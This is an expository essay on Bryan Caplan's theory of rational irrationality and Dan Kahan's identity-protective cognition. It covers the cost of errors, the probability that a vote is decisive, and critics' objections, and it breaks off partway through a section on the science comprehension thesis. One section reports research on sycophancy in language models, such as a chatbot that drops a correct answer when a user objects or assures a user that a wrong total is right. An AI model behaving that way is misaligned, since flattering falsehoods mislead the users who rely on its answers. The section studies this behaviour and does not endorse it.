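# Rational irrationality and identity-protective cognition when error costs nothing

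## What a false belief costs the person who holds it

The economist Bryan Caplan's theory of rational irrationality and the legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition both try to explain why intelligent people hold false beliefs about politics, religion and other contested subjects. Both theories rest on the fact that some errors hurt the person who makes them and others do not. Two errors from Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, one about the price of oranges and one about the age of the earth, show the difference.

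Suppose a shopper thinks oranges cost a dollar each when the shop charges 50 cents, and so buys six a month instead of ten. Each of the four missing oranges would have been worth more to the shopper than 50 cents, by 25 cents on average if demand falls in a straight line, so the mistake costs about a dollar a month. Caplan draws this loss as a triangle whose area is half the error in price times the error in quantity. A shopper who misjudges the price by twice as much loses four times as much, because the error in quantity doubles too.

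Someone who believes that the earth began in 4004 BC, the date that Bishop James Ussher worked out from the Bible in the seventeenth century, goes to work, eats lunch and watches television just as a neighbour does who accepts the geologists' figure of about 4.5 billion years. The believer is wrong about the earth's age by a factor of roughly 750,000 but loses nothing, whereas the shopper lost money by being wrong by a factor of two.

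The reason is that false beliefs do harm mostly through the actions they lead to. Let T be the action a person would take knowing the truth, and F the action she takes because it would suit her if her false belief were true. Let u measure how well each action actually turns out for her. The belief's cost to her, called the private cost of error, is then u(T) − u(F). For the shopper, T is buying ten oranges, F is buying six, and the difference is a dollar. For the believer in 4004 BC, T and F are the same daily routine, so the difference is zero however large the error.

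How much a false belief harms the person who holds it depends on their situation as well as on the belief. Most people could think that the American Civil War came before the American Revolution and never suffer for it, but a history student might fail an exam and a history professor might lose their reputation. Other false beliefs, such as Caplan's example of thinking one can outrun a cheetah, are dangerous only in circumstances that almost never arise.

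### Harm that falls on other people

An error can also do great damage but little harm to the person who makes it, because the damage falls on strangers. Economists distinguish the private cost of an action from its social cost, which counts the harm to everyone, and Caplan illustrates the gap with car exhaust. Suppose a driver would pay a tenth of a cent to be rid of her own emissions, and 999,999 strangers who breathe the same air would each pay the same. The private cost of her pollution is a tenth of a cent, while the social cost is $1,000. If all million people drive, their pollution costs $1 billion in total, or $1,000 each, but each driver would save herself only a tenth of a cent by stopping.

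The same arithmetic applies to false beliefs, though the driver in this story holds none. A member of a hiring committee who misjudges two candidates may leave all her colleagues with the worse one. But her opinion is only one influence on the decision, so her expected loss is her own share of the damage multiplied by the chance that she made the difference. For one voter among millions that chance is close to zero, which is why Caplan applies his theory chiefly to elections.

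According to Caplan's *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001), religious and political errors both have almost no repercussions for the person who holds them. Their effects on other people can differ a good deal. One person's belief that the world was created in 4004 BC doesn't affect anyone else, but if enough voters share a false belief about foreign trade, it can become a law that binds people who never held the belief.

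### Ignorance and bias

Whether an error that has little effect on the person who makes it counts as irrational depends on the standard. Epistemic rationality means fitting one's beliefs to the evidence. Instrumental rationality means that a person chooses "suitable means to her ends", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) puts it. Someone who believes the world was created in 4004 BC and dismisses the geological evidence falls short of the epistemic standard, but she does nothing that defeats her goals unless knowing the truth is one of them.

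It can even be instrumentally rational not to gather information, if doing so isn't worth the effort. Economists call this rational ignorance. Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, a set of encyclopedia entries, treats information as a good like any other. It lowers the chance of acting on a false belief but takes effort to acquire, mainly time, so a person does best to keep learning until another hour is no longer worth it. Someone who can earn nothing from knowledge of ancient Egypt has no economic reason to study it. An hour spent studying politicians' voting records might lead a voter to a candidate who is $100 better for her, but the hour is worth only $100 multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election.

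American survey figures from the 1990s roughly fit this account. Caplan quotes a table in which 94 percent of adults knew that a president's term lasts four years, 52 percent knew that each state has two senators, and 30 percent knew that members of the House of Representatives serve two-year terms. If people learned about politics only for its practical value, we would expect them to know even less, so they evidently learn some of it for other reasons.

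But rational ignorance should leave people unsure of themselves. In graduate lecture notes, Caplan (2001) distinguishes ignorance, which produces random errors, from irrationality, which produces systematic errors that lean in one direction. If a thousand people guessed the age of the earth with no information, their answers would scatter widely and few of them would feel certain. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain why a thousand people would agree on 4004 BC and take offence when geologists disagree. Part of the agreement may be innocent, since many of them will have believed what their parents and teachers told them, but their resistance to later evidence is harder to explain that way.

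Psychologists explain much of this resistance by motivated reasoning, which is handling evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the starting point for much later work, the social psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to reach the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer. People with a directional goal cannot believe the conclusion at will, but need a case that would persuade a "dispassionate observer". They search their memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion, and accept it if the case holds up. They do not notice that the search was lopsided, or that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different answer. When they cannot build a respectable case, they usually accept the unwelcome answer.

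One of Kunda's own experiments shows the pattern on a small scale. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it presented the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference. The comparison with men helps test a rival explanation that had troubled earlier studies, that heavy coffee drinkers might doubt the article simply because they already had grounds for thinking coffee safe. Men presumably had the same grounds but nothing at stake. The design depends on that assumption, and Kunda conceded that most experiments of this type remained open to the rival explanation. In a later study by Sherman and Kunda, readers with a reason to reject a piece of caffeine research listed fewer strengths in its methods. They still rated its strong parts above its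 weak ones, so the bias had limits.

People often reason better when a mistake has greater consequences. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to others, or expected those judgments to affect somebody's life. These people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Announcing the stakes after people had seen the evidence made no difference. Some errors persisted whatever the incentive, including hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it all along. Higher stakes can improve reasoning only when people have a better method available.

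### Free to get wrong, costly to abandon

The formula for private cost, u(T) − u(F), omits how other people react to a belief itself, whatever its holder does about it. Caplan observes that a man alone on a desert island could safely hold practically any view of history. If a second castaway arrives, an odd view may lose the man some of the newcomer's respect and help. On questions like these, Caplan writes, "the danger is deviance, not error", because the newcomer judges the view against his own opinions. If those opinions are absurd, a man with an accurate view of history runs the same risk when the newcomer hears him scoff at them.

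Giving up a false belief can therefore harm a person even when holding it does not. In a congregation where everyone believes the Earth was created in 4004 BC, a member who comes to accept the geologists' date gains nothing practical by being right and may lose friends. In a university geology department, social pressure favours the geologists' date, which happens to be correct.

A false belief can offer comfort or standing with other people. A castaway alone on the island may still prefer some beliefs because they flatter or console him, but he has no one to gain standing with. Caplan lists comfort, security and a sense of identity as the main reasons for wanting a false belief, and treatment by others as an indirect one. Kahan emphasizes standing in the group. In his theory, people protect the beliefs that mark them as members because they would lose that standing if they dissented.

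In practice, comfort and identity are hard to distinguish as motives. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is bad for her. She may resist the news because it spoils a pleasure, or because she sees being a coffee drinker as part of who she is. Some psychologists suspect that identity underlies all motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues find the idea attractive but unproven, partly because similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks that have no bearing on self-image.

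A group can punish only the dissent it can see, and a member who changes her mind may keep quiet. The threat of punishment is therefore a more direct explanation of why people repeat their group's views than of why they believe them.

### The same question about language models

Developers build a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In pre-training, the program repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, while an algorithm adjusts its numerical settings to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then refine it in post-training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a mixture of methods. One is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Another is approval training, which adjusts the model toward answers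 people prefer, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the model writes answers to a prompt, human raters or a second model that predicts their ratings score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and computer code, developers can reward correct results directly. In general conversation they weigh several signals, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like an answer alongside whether it is correct and safe. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In a typical case, a chatbot gives the right answer, then retracts it when the user objects without giving a reason.

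This behaviour has sources other than approval training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high on sycophancy measures as they did afterward. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that even base models shift toward a wrong answer that someone suggests in the prompt, and shift further if that person is a professor. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained model.

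A rater who cannot check an answer can still like it, and approval may then reward a pleasing falsehood much as a congregation rewards a shared one. A model trained on approval may come to treat the pleasing claim as true, or it may only learn to state it. The model's internal belief is what its internal states and its behaviour across contexts indicate that it treats as true, which may differ from what it states. Suppose a chatbot assures a user that a mistaken total is correct. If it then uses the right total in a later calculation, the flattery probably affected only what it stated. If the wrong total also appears in work that the user will never see, the error may have reached its internal belief.

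## Caplan's theory of rational irrationality

Caplan explains false beliefs the way an economist explains how many oranges a shopper buys, by preference and price. People enjoy holding some beliefs more than others, whether or not the beliefs are true. The price of a false belief is the harm people suffer when they act on it. Caplan calls the theory rational irrationality because it says that people depart further from unbiased belief when the price to them personally is lower.

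Other economists had already modelled belief as partly a matter of choice. Caplan credits George Akerlof and William Dickens, whose *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982) describes workers in dangerous jobs who prefer to believe the work is safe. A worker who believes this may go without safety equipment and get hurt. Caplan built his theory around the difference between this worker and a voter, who personally risks much less by holding a comforting belief.

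### The demand for irrationality

The theory depends on people caring what they believe, apart from any practical use the belief has. Many economists doubt that anyone could observe such a preference. Caplan recalls Gary Becker, a Nobel laureate in economics, telling him at dinner that you can't believe what people say, although Becker still listened when the waiter named the house specialties. Caplan's own evidence comes partly from introspection, since he dislikes being wrong even when the mistake has no practical consequences. Delusions also tend to be flattering. A man who is wrong about who he is may think he is Napoleon, but hardly ever Napoleon's dishwasher. Caplan cites memoirs too, including that of Whittaker Chambers, an American who renounced Communism and wrote that he broke with it "slowly, reluctantly, in agony". But Chambers had built his adult life on his beliefs, so his agony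 is weak evidence of how attached an ordinary voter is to an opinion about tariffs.

Caplan draws the theory as a demand curve. The horizontal axis measures the quantity of irrationality, meaning how far a person's belief lies from the unbiased one. The vertical axis measures its price, the wealth she gives up by moving one unit further away. The curve slopes down, meaning that people choose less irrationality as its price rises. For example, a nationalist may enjoy thinking that foreign products are overpriced junk. In conversation the belief costs him nothing, so he can hold it in its most extreme form. But if he needs a washing machine, and the domestic model costs $300 more than a foreign one of the same quality, he may decide that foreign goods are not so bad.

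People can differ in how sharply they respond to price. If the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in price makes a person much more reasonable, and if it is steep, only a large rise has that effect. Most economists assume the curve is a vertical line at zero, which describes someone with no wish to be irrational even when it is free. Caplan calls this the neoclassical curve, after the mainstream school of economics. His near-neoclassical curve stays close to that line at ordinary prices and moves away from it only when the price is almost zero. A person with this curve looks fully rational when she shops or works, so an economist who studied only markets would never notice her bias.

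Even when irrationality is free, people want only a limited amount of it, just as a diner at an all-you-can-eat buffet stops when another bite would give her no pleasure. Economists call that amount the satiation point, and it lies where the demand curve meets the horizontal axis. A voter at this point believes whatever makes him feel best, which might be a wild conspiracy theory, a slightly rosy view of his country or, on some questions, the truth. Caplan gives the example of people who hate Italian food, who don't gorge on pizza even when it is free.

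Economists can't derive the satiation point from theory, because it depends on taste and nobody has a unit for comparing a biased view of trade with a biased view of the afterlife. The model therefore firmly predicts only that people become less biased as bias becomes more expensive.

### The price of a mistaken vote

Suppose a referendum offers policy A and policy B, and A would be $10,000 better for a certain voter. She wrongly believes that B is better and votes for it. Her mistake costs her $10,000 only if her vote changes the result, which happens only in the rare case that all the other votes tie. If D is the amount she would pay to have A rather than B, and p is the probability that her vote is decisive, the expected cost of her mistake is p × D. This is the private cost of error, u(T) − u(F), applied to elections.

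If p is 1 in 10 million, a realistic value for a close American state, the mistake costs $10,000 divided by 10 million, or a tenth of a cent. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polls to estimate p a week before the 2008 presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would be tied, given that it was necessary. They estimated p at about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the states where a vote was most likely to matter, and 1 in 60 million for the average American, for whom the $10,000 mistake costs a sixtieth of a cent. Gelman (2016) gave higher estimates for that year's competitive states, between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 5 million, but even the highest makes the mistake cost only a cent.

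Caplan rounds p, the probability that one vote decides the election, down to zero. He concludes that political irrationality is free, so voters consume as much of it as they want. He also works out what happens when everyone does this. Suppose that import restrictions would leave each voter $1,000 worse off, and that each voter gets $10 worth of pleasure from believing in them. A voter gains from holding the belief as long as $1,000 × p is less than $10, or p is below 1 percent. Every voter therefore believes in the restrictions and votes for them, and each ends up with $10 of pleasure and a $1,000 loss. No voter could escape the loss by changing only her own behaviour.

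Caplan argues that voters have some sense of how small p is, even though they often say that every vote matters. He reasons that people who really expected to decide elections would pay a good deal to vote, yet poll taxes, which were charges for voting, significantly reduced turnout. He guesses that a tax of a couple of hundred dollars would cut turnout in an American presidential election from 50 percent to 5 percent. Poll taxes also kept away people who could not afford them, so the drop in turnout is an imperfect guide to what voters believed about their influence.

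### Standby rationality

The model appears to require an odd mental feat. A person would have to work out the truth, compare the pleasure of rejecting it with the cost, and then erase it from her mind. Caplan likens this to doublethink in George Orwell's novel *1984*, whose Party intellectuals alter their own memories, know that they are doing so, and convince themselves that they are not. He thinks doublethink is more realistic than it sounds, but his theory can do without it. He offers a milder sequence of five steps:

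1. On subjects where a person has no emotional stake in the answer, she reasons normally.
2. On subjects where she has such a stake, she keeps a lookout for questions on which a false belief would cost her a lot.
3. If she sees no such cost, she believes whatever feels best.
4. If she does see one, she disciplines her thinking and becomes more objective.
5. She balances the pain of losing her illusions against the cost of keeping them.

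People take these steps without spelling them out, much as a driver unlocks her car and sits down without thinking about each action. In this version, the believer's critical faculties stay on "standby", in Caplan's word, until an error looks dangerous, so she does not first learn the truth and then discard it. This is close to the lopsided search that Kunda described, but Caplan adds that people will search more fairly when being wrong looks dangerous.

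A person can only watch for costly errors if she can sense the cost before she knows the truth. Caplan's key assumption is that "on some level" people have accurate expectations about what a comforting belief will cost them. This is plausible for a surgeon who wants to believe that he operates well when drunk, since anyone can picture the lawsuits. It is less plausible for someone who saves too little for retirement and sees no harm for thirty years.

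Caplan's most detailed example is Joseph Stalin's treatment of science. Marxist philosophers objected to both genetics and modern physics, which they thought contradicted materialism. In biology, Stalin backed the quack Trofim Lysenko, and thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their posts. In physics, Lysenko's imitators planned a conference to start a similar purge, but it was abruptly cancelled, and Caplan argues that Stalin must have given the order. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic project, had asked its chief scientist, Igor Kurchatov, whether relativity and quantum mechanics were contrary to materialism. Kurchatov answered that rejecting the theories would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin also rewarded the atomic scientists with higher pay, cars and country houses, although Marxist doctrine elsewhere discouraged paying people for success.

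Caplan argues that hunger in the countryside did not threaten Stalin's power but the lack of a nuclear weapon did, so Stalin could safely believe in Marxist biology but not Marxist physics. The contrast fits the theory well, though other explanations fit it too. Stalin may have privately scoffed at the doctrine, though Caplan thinks this unlikely because most biographers describe Stalin as fairly sincere. Stalin might also have protected the physicists as a precaution, without changing his mind about quantum mechanics. And Kurchatov had given Beria information of a kind that no biologist with equal authority seems to have supplied about crops.

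Caplan gives a more ordinary example from his teaching. When he tells beginning students that pushing up wages increases unemployment, many disbelieve him and some become angry. Yet when the same students fill in "Salary Requirements" on a job application, they don't ask for a million dollars a year, because they know that asking for more makes them less likely to get the job. Perhaps they understood the economics from the start, but Caplan asks why they would then be angry at a professor for saying what they already believed. The students may not be contradicting themselves, however. An applicant who knows that an employer can hire someone cheaper can consistently think that employers would keep most of their staff if a law raised everyone's wages at once.

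Caplan accepts that such examples can't prove the theory, and laboratory evidence on incentives is mixed. He discusses Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's review of 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for performing well. Most often, higher pay made no difference to average performance, and no replicated study had eliminated violations of rationality by raising pay alone. Caplan answers that experiments rarely last more than a few hours, which is too short for people to take a class or seek advice, and that volunteers are often trying their best already. He adds that few experiments touch on religion or politics, where people may have a motive to get the answer wrong. These replies explain why the experiments might have missed the effect, but they are not evidence that it exists. He does cite one study in which people became less overconfident when they had to bet money on their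 beliefs.

Economist Tyler Cowen, Caplan's colleague at George Mason University, included in a list of economists' lies the idea that irrationality disappears when the stakes are higher. Caplan called this an exaggerated version of his thesis, which requires only that irrationality decrease. Some opponents accept this weaker claim. Donald Wittman, a leading defender of voters' rationality, agreed in *Reply to Caplan* that people are more likely to be irrational or uninformed when it costs them little. He included "uninformed" because ignorance and irrationality are often hard to tell apart.

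### Errors that do not cancel out

Rational ignorance also follows from a tiny p, and economists had used it for decades to explain why voters know so little. But ignorance alone should do little harm in a large electorate. Caplan considers a case in which 99 percent of voters choose at random and 1 percent are well informed. In an electorate of 100 million, the 99 million random votes split almost evenly, typically leaving a gap of about 10,000. If the million informed voters divide 60 to 40, their margin of 200,000 decides the election. Political scientists call this the Miracle of Aggregation. A similar effect occurred in a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average of 787 guesses was off by one pound.

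The miracle of aggregation fails if voters' errors are even slightly biased in one direction. If 51 percent of the uninformed voters favour the worse candidate, their votes give him a margin of almost 2 million, and he wins even if every informed voter opposes him. Caplan therefore had to show that the public's errors are biased in one direction.

Caplan's main evidence is the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, conducted in 1996 by the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University. Interviewers asked 250 economists with doctorates and 1,510 randomly chosen members of the public the same questions. Caplan found that the two groups' answers differed significantly at the 1 percent level on 34 of 37 questions. If the groups thought alike, we would expect fewer than one question to show so large a difference by chance.

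Caplan sorts the disagreements into four biases. The public underestimates the benefits of dealing with foreigners. Caplan reports that 47 percent of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80 percent of economists said it was not a reason at all. The public also distrusts markets. He notes that 89 percent of economists attributed a rise in oil prices that year to supply and demand, compared with 26 percent of the public. The third bias, which he calls make-work bias, is the tendency to treat lost jobs as a harm even when the economy produces as much with fewer workers. The last is pessimism. Most of the public thought living standards had fallen over the previous twenty years.

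All of this counts as error only if the economists are right. Critics suspect that economists like markets because they are well paid and secure, or because they are conservative. Caplan found that income had no effect on people's answers once he controlled for their other characteristics, and that job security had only a small effect. The typical economist was a moderate Democrat, and adjusting for party and ideology slightly widened the gap between economists and the public. Caplan admits that these checks can't rule out a mistake that economists share because of their training. But some public errors can be identified without an expert. In a 1995 survey that Caplan cites, 41 percent of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget and only 14 percent named Social Security, although foreign aid is a tiny share of spending.

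In *Critical Review Symposium on My Book*, Caplan responded to the concern that the survey's statistically significant differences might still be small. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average gap between economists and the public was 0.52, other things equal, while the gap between very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans was only 0.30.

The survey is therefore good evidence that the public's errors are systematic, but poor evidence of why. Respondents lost nothing by answering wrongly, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have been more accurate with more at stake. Another result could support a different explanation, that people were wrong because nobody had taught them economics. The gap between economists and the most educated members of the public was 77 percent of the average gap, while for the least educated it was 133 percent.

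### Voters who know the policy will fail

In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky had drawn a different conclusion from the small value of p, the probability that one vote decides an election. In their theory of expressive voting, people vote as fans cheer at a football game, to show loyalty and not to affect the score. A shopkeeper who refuses to serve black customers loses their money, but he can vote for a racist policy without losing any. Expressive voters don't need false beliefs. As Caplan describes it, an expressive supporter of tariffs knows that they make Americans poorer and votes for them anyway because it feels patriotic, while a rationally irrational supporter sincerely thinks that they make Americans richer.

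Brennan and Lomasky give the example of a vote between a disastrous war with honour and a prosperous peace without it. Each voter might choose peace if the decision were hers alone, yet a majority could vote for war because each knows that her vote will change nothing. Caplan finds this possible but strange. He argues that enthusiasts for a war usually expect to win it quickly and would lose much of their enthusiasm if they expected ruin. He cites a scene from *Gone with the Wind* in which Southern gentlemen are sure that they will beat the Yankees in one battle and turn on Rhett Butler for mentioning that the South has no cannon factories. More generally, Caplan argues that few supporters of tariffs think protection does harm, and that supporting it would stop feeling good if they believed it did.

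The same person may hold both attitudes, and both theories predict the same vote. They differ on what the voter would say if honesty were rewarded, so researchers offer bets or pay for correct survey answers.

### Ignorance or irrationality

Jeffrey Friedman, editor of the journal *Critical Review*, argued that Caplan had mistaken ignorance for irrationality. In *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?*, his contribution to Cato Unbound's online debate about Caplan's book, he described a conference on Peter Bauer, an economist who held that foreign aid harms the countries that receive it. The economists present wondered why Scandinavian countries kept giving aid, and some suggested that it made Scandinavians feel good. Friedman asked whether anyone had translated Bauer into Finnish, Norwegian or Swedish. He reasoned that economic arguments are counterintuitive, so people who have never encountered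 them can be wrong without relaxing their intellectual standards. He also doubted that most people have high standards to relax, because he had met very few who habitually give the other side a fair hearing.

Caplan (2006) answered in *Reply to My Critics* that people who were merely ignorant would be unsure of themselves and grateful for free information. Instead, people who have never studied international trade hold firm opinions about it and lash out at those who disagree, much as believers dismiss rival religions without examining them. Caplan calls this "cognitive nepotism", by analogy with a businessman who may employ a favourite nephew who is bad at his job, but will fire him if the losses become large enough.

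Confidence in a belief is weaker evidence for Caplan's theory than anger at being contradicted. Someone who has heard only one side of a question may be confident because she doesn't know there is another. Her anger when someone contradicts her suggests that she is attached to the belief, but it doesn't show that she would drop it if holding it began to harm her. That prediction distinguishes Caplan's theory from other accounts of motivated reasoning.

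Friedman then made the more philosophical objection that nobody can believe what he knows to be false, so false beliefs must be honest mistakes. Caplan (2006) replied by describing someone who hastily accepts conclusions he would like to be true and is sceptical of those he dislikes. This person never believes something he knows is false, yet he is still responsible for some of his errors. This answer works, and it relies on the milder, five-step version of the psychology.

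Friedman's own explanation of why people make better shoppers than voters poses a harder challenge. In *The Answer May Be Libertarianism* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he pointed out that shoppers get feedback. Someone who dislikes one brand of ice cream can try another without a theory of why the first tasted bad. A voter who wants the government to improve ice cream has to know in advance which policy will work. Shoppers suffer from their own mistakes and discover them quickly, while voters do neither, so we can't learn from comparing them which difference explains why people shop better than they vote.

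Choices that people make only once or twice, such as a career or a house, would be a better test. The stakes are high, so Caplan would expect people to think carefully and avoid wishful errors. Friedman would expect more mistakes, because people have little chance to experiment. Caplan himself mentions people who overestimate their chances of an academic job and waste their twenties on a doctorate. If many people make that mistake, high stakes are not always enough to activate their standby rationality.

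Friedman also argued that people who understood how little their votes counted would not vote. In *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the legal scholar Ilya Somin replies that this would follow only if a vote had no chance of affecting the outcome. If the chance is small, it may be worth spending half an hour at a polling station but not a hundred hours studying economic policy. Somin was defending rational ignorance, but Caplan needs a similar answer, because his voters must also sense that their errors will have little effect on them and still vote.

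### Why voters do not believe worse things

If individual voters lose nothing by being irrational, it is surprising that they aren't more irrational. *Myth of the Rational Academic*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes Cowen's version of this objection. Cowen observed that many people believe in astrology, yet few demand that their leaders govern by it. He asked what in Caplan's theory stops voters from indulging in irrationality until the results are truly dire. The post replies that they may already have done so, because today's politics is perhaps dire compared with what rational voters would produce.

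Another answer within Caplan's model is that a voter's satiation point can lie close to the truth. A voter who enjoys blaming foreigners for unemployment may get no further pleasure from thinking that the stars should set interest rates. But nobody can locate the satiation point except by looking at what voters believe, so this answer can fit any amount of irrationality. Cowen also noted, in remarks reproduced by Econlib (2007), that voters in many northern European countries seem to try harder to get at the truth. A single vote has little influence in those countries too, so that can't explain the difference. Caplan would have to attribute it to different tastes in belief, which his theory takes as given. Cowen himself suggested that conformity both encourages and limits political irrationality, which brings in the group loyalty at the centre of Kahan's theory.

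Other evidence suggests that people indulge doubtful beliefs even when they bear the consequences. Shoppers spend extra on locally produced and fair trade goods, and some parents leave their children unvaccinated. The shoppers are an uncertain case because someone who likes supporting a nearby farmer can pay more for his apples without holding a false belief. Only a shopper who wrongly thinks that her purchase enriches the region is paying for an error. Refusing a vaccine is a clearer example when it rests on a false belief about the danger, because the family bears much of the risk of disease.

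Such cases are compatible with a demand curve that slopes down. Caplan expects a few people to keep their beliefs even when the consequences are terrible. He cites the anthropologist Robert Edgerton on sati, the practice in which a Hindu widow died on her husband's funeral pyre expecting great rewards in the afterlife. Even in Bengal, where it was most common, fewer than 10 percent of widows chose it, and relatives murdered some of the women who died. The vaccine and shopping cases instead cast doubt on the near-neoclassical curve, on which people give up almost all irrationality at ordinary market prices. Caplan uses that curve to draw his sharpest contrast between markets and politics, and concludes that societies should leave more decisions to markets. If people are also quite irrational as shoppers and parents, the case for that conclusion is weaker.

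### Voters who care about other people

The p × D calculation assumed that the voter counts only her own $10,000, but most voters don't seem to think this way. Caplan agrees that a voter's material interests poorly predict her vote, and that people support what they think is best for society. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that this changes the calculation. In *"Rationality" does not imply "self-interested"* (2009), Gelman compares a vote to a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning a better life for hundreds of millions of people.

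The expected social benefit of a vote also doesn't shrink as the electorate grows. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008) argues that p, the chance that one vote is decisive, falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, while the total benefit to society rises in proportion to the population, so their product stays about the same. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that p is at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. This means p can't be much below one divided by the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion. With 10 million voters and an underdog who has a 25 percent chance, p is at least 1 in 20 million. The proof assumes that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak, and it covers only elections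 without an intermediate stage such as the American electoral college.

Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in total. If a vote in a close state has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, a vote for that candidate is worth $3,000 to society. A voter who cares about a stranger's dollar one hundredth as much as her own would value that vote at $30. At the average American's chance of 1 in 60 million, she would value it at $5. Caplan's example put the pleasure of believing in import restrictions at $10. If that belief would make her choose the wrong candidate, she has reason to give it up in a close state, but not if her vote has only the average chance of mattering. The price of irrationality is low for this voter, but it is far above the tenth of a cent that a selfish voter pays.

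Caplan's formula can't measure this price properly, because he defines D as what the voter would pay to get the better policy. One hundredth of $30 billion is $300 million, which hardly anyone could pay, however much they cared. He also rounds p to zero, which removes even an enormous benefit to other people from the calculation.

A defender of Caplan can reply that if an altruistic voter helps to bring in a harmful tariff, strangers bear almost all of the loss, and she may never learn that the tariff caused it, so little would trigger her standby rationality. Wanting to help also doesn't make her right about what would help. *Voting is Rational After All* cites Caplan for the point that the social benefit can determine how people vote even if they perceive it inaccurately. A mistaken altruist may therefore go to the polls more readily than a selfish voter with the same false belief, and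 cast the same harmful vote. Gelman doubts that calculations of this kind are why people vote, though he thinks they show that voting can be rational.

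## Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition

Kahan, like Caplan, starts from the fact that being wrong about politics does an ordinary person almost no harm. But while Caplan considers how much she enjoys holding an opinion, Kahan considers how her friends would treat her if she gave it up.

The fullest version of his argument is in Kahan's *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015). It has four steps:

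1. One citizen's view of climate change affects no outcome. If she misunderstands the subject, neither she nor anyone she cares about faces more danger as a result.
2. On a few factual questions, the answer has become a badge of membership. People take it as a sign of which group someone belongs to and whether she is loyal.
3. A person who departs from her group on such a question can lose her friends' trust, her standing and even her livelihood.
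4. She therefore does better for herself by reading evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with her group than in a way that leads her to the truth.

In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017), Kahan defines identity-protective cognition as the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence selectively, in patterns that match the beliefs of one's group. The tendency results from incentives like those of an estate agent in a town where almost everyone thinks global warming is a hoax. The agent would gain nothing practical by accepting the scientists' view, and might lose clients by mentioning it.

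The argument works even if the penalty for dissent is mild, as long as it exceeds the practical benefit of being right. For a selfish voter, that benefit is a fraction of a cent. An altruistic voter in a close state, who might value a correct vote at $30, would need a stronger reason to side with her friends, but the prospect of losing a few of them would probably be enough.

A group's position can also be correct. Liberals who accept that humans are warming the planet agree with climate scientists, but they may hold that view because other liberals do. Kahan doesn't treat identity-protective cognition as a conservative failing, and *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013) reported evidence against the idea that conservatives are especially prone to it.

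### The tragedy of the commons

Suppose that a good climate policy would be worth 100 points to every citizen, and that the country will adopt it only if most citizens follow the evidence. One woman's friends hold a false view of the subject, and agreeing with them is worth 10 points to her. The numbers are only illustrative. Her total depends on what she does and on what everybody else does:

| | Most other citizens follow the evidence | Most other citizens follow their groups |
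|---|---|---|
| **She follows the evidence** | 100 | 0 |
| **She follows her group** | 110 | 10 |

Whatever other citizens do, she is 10 points better off following her group. A 1 in 10 million chance of tipping the decision would add only a hundred-thousandth of a point to the value of following the evidence. But if every citizen is in her position and reasons as she does, each gets 10 points when they could have had 100.

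In a lecture that his Yale research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, put online, Kahan called this the "tragedy of the science communications commons". The name alludes to a parable in which herders each gain by grazing one more animal on a shared pasture, but together ruin it. Kahan concludes that public conflict over climate change comes, in a sense, from too much rationality, because people are so good at working out how holding a belief will affect their own lives.

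The table assumes that the woman's friends keep their opinion. If they all changed their minds together, she would get her 10 points for believing the truth. A group could therefore escape Kahan's trap if its members changed their minds together, even though none of them wants to go first. Caplan's voters are different because each of them enjoys believing in import restrictions whatever the neighbours think.

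### The science comprehension thesis

A simpler explanation is that people disagree with scientists because they know little science and reason badly about risk. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, call this the science comprehension thesis. If it is right, people who understand more science should agree more with scientists and with one another.

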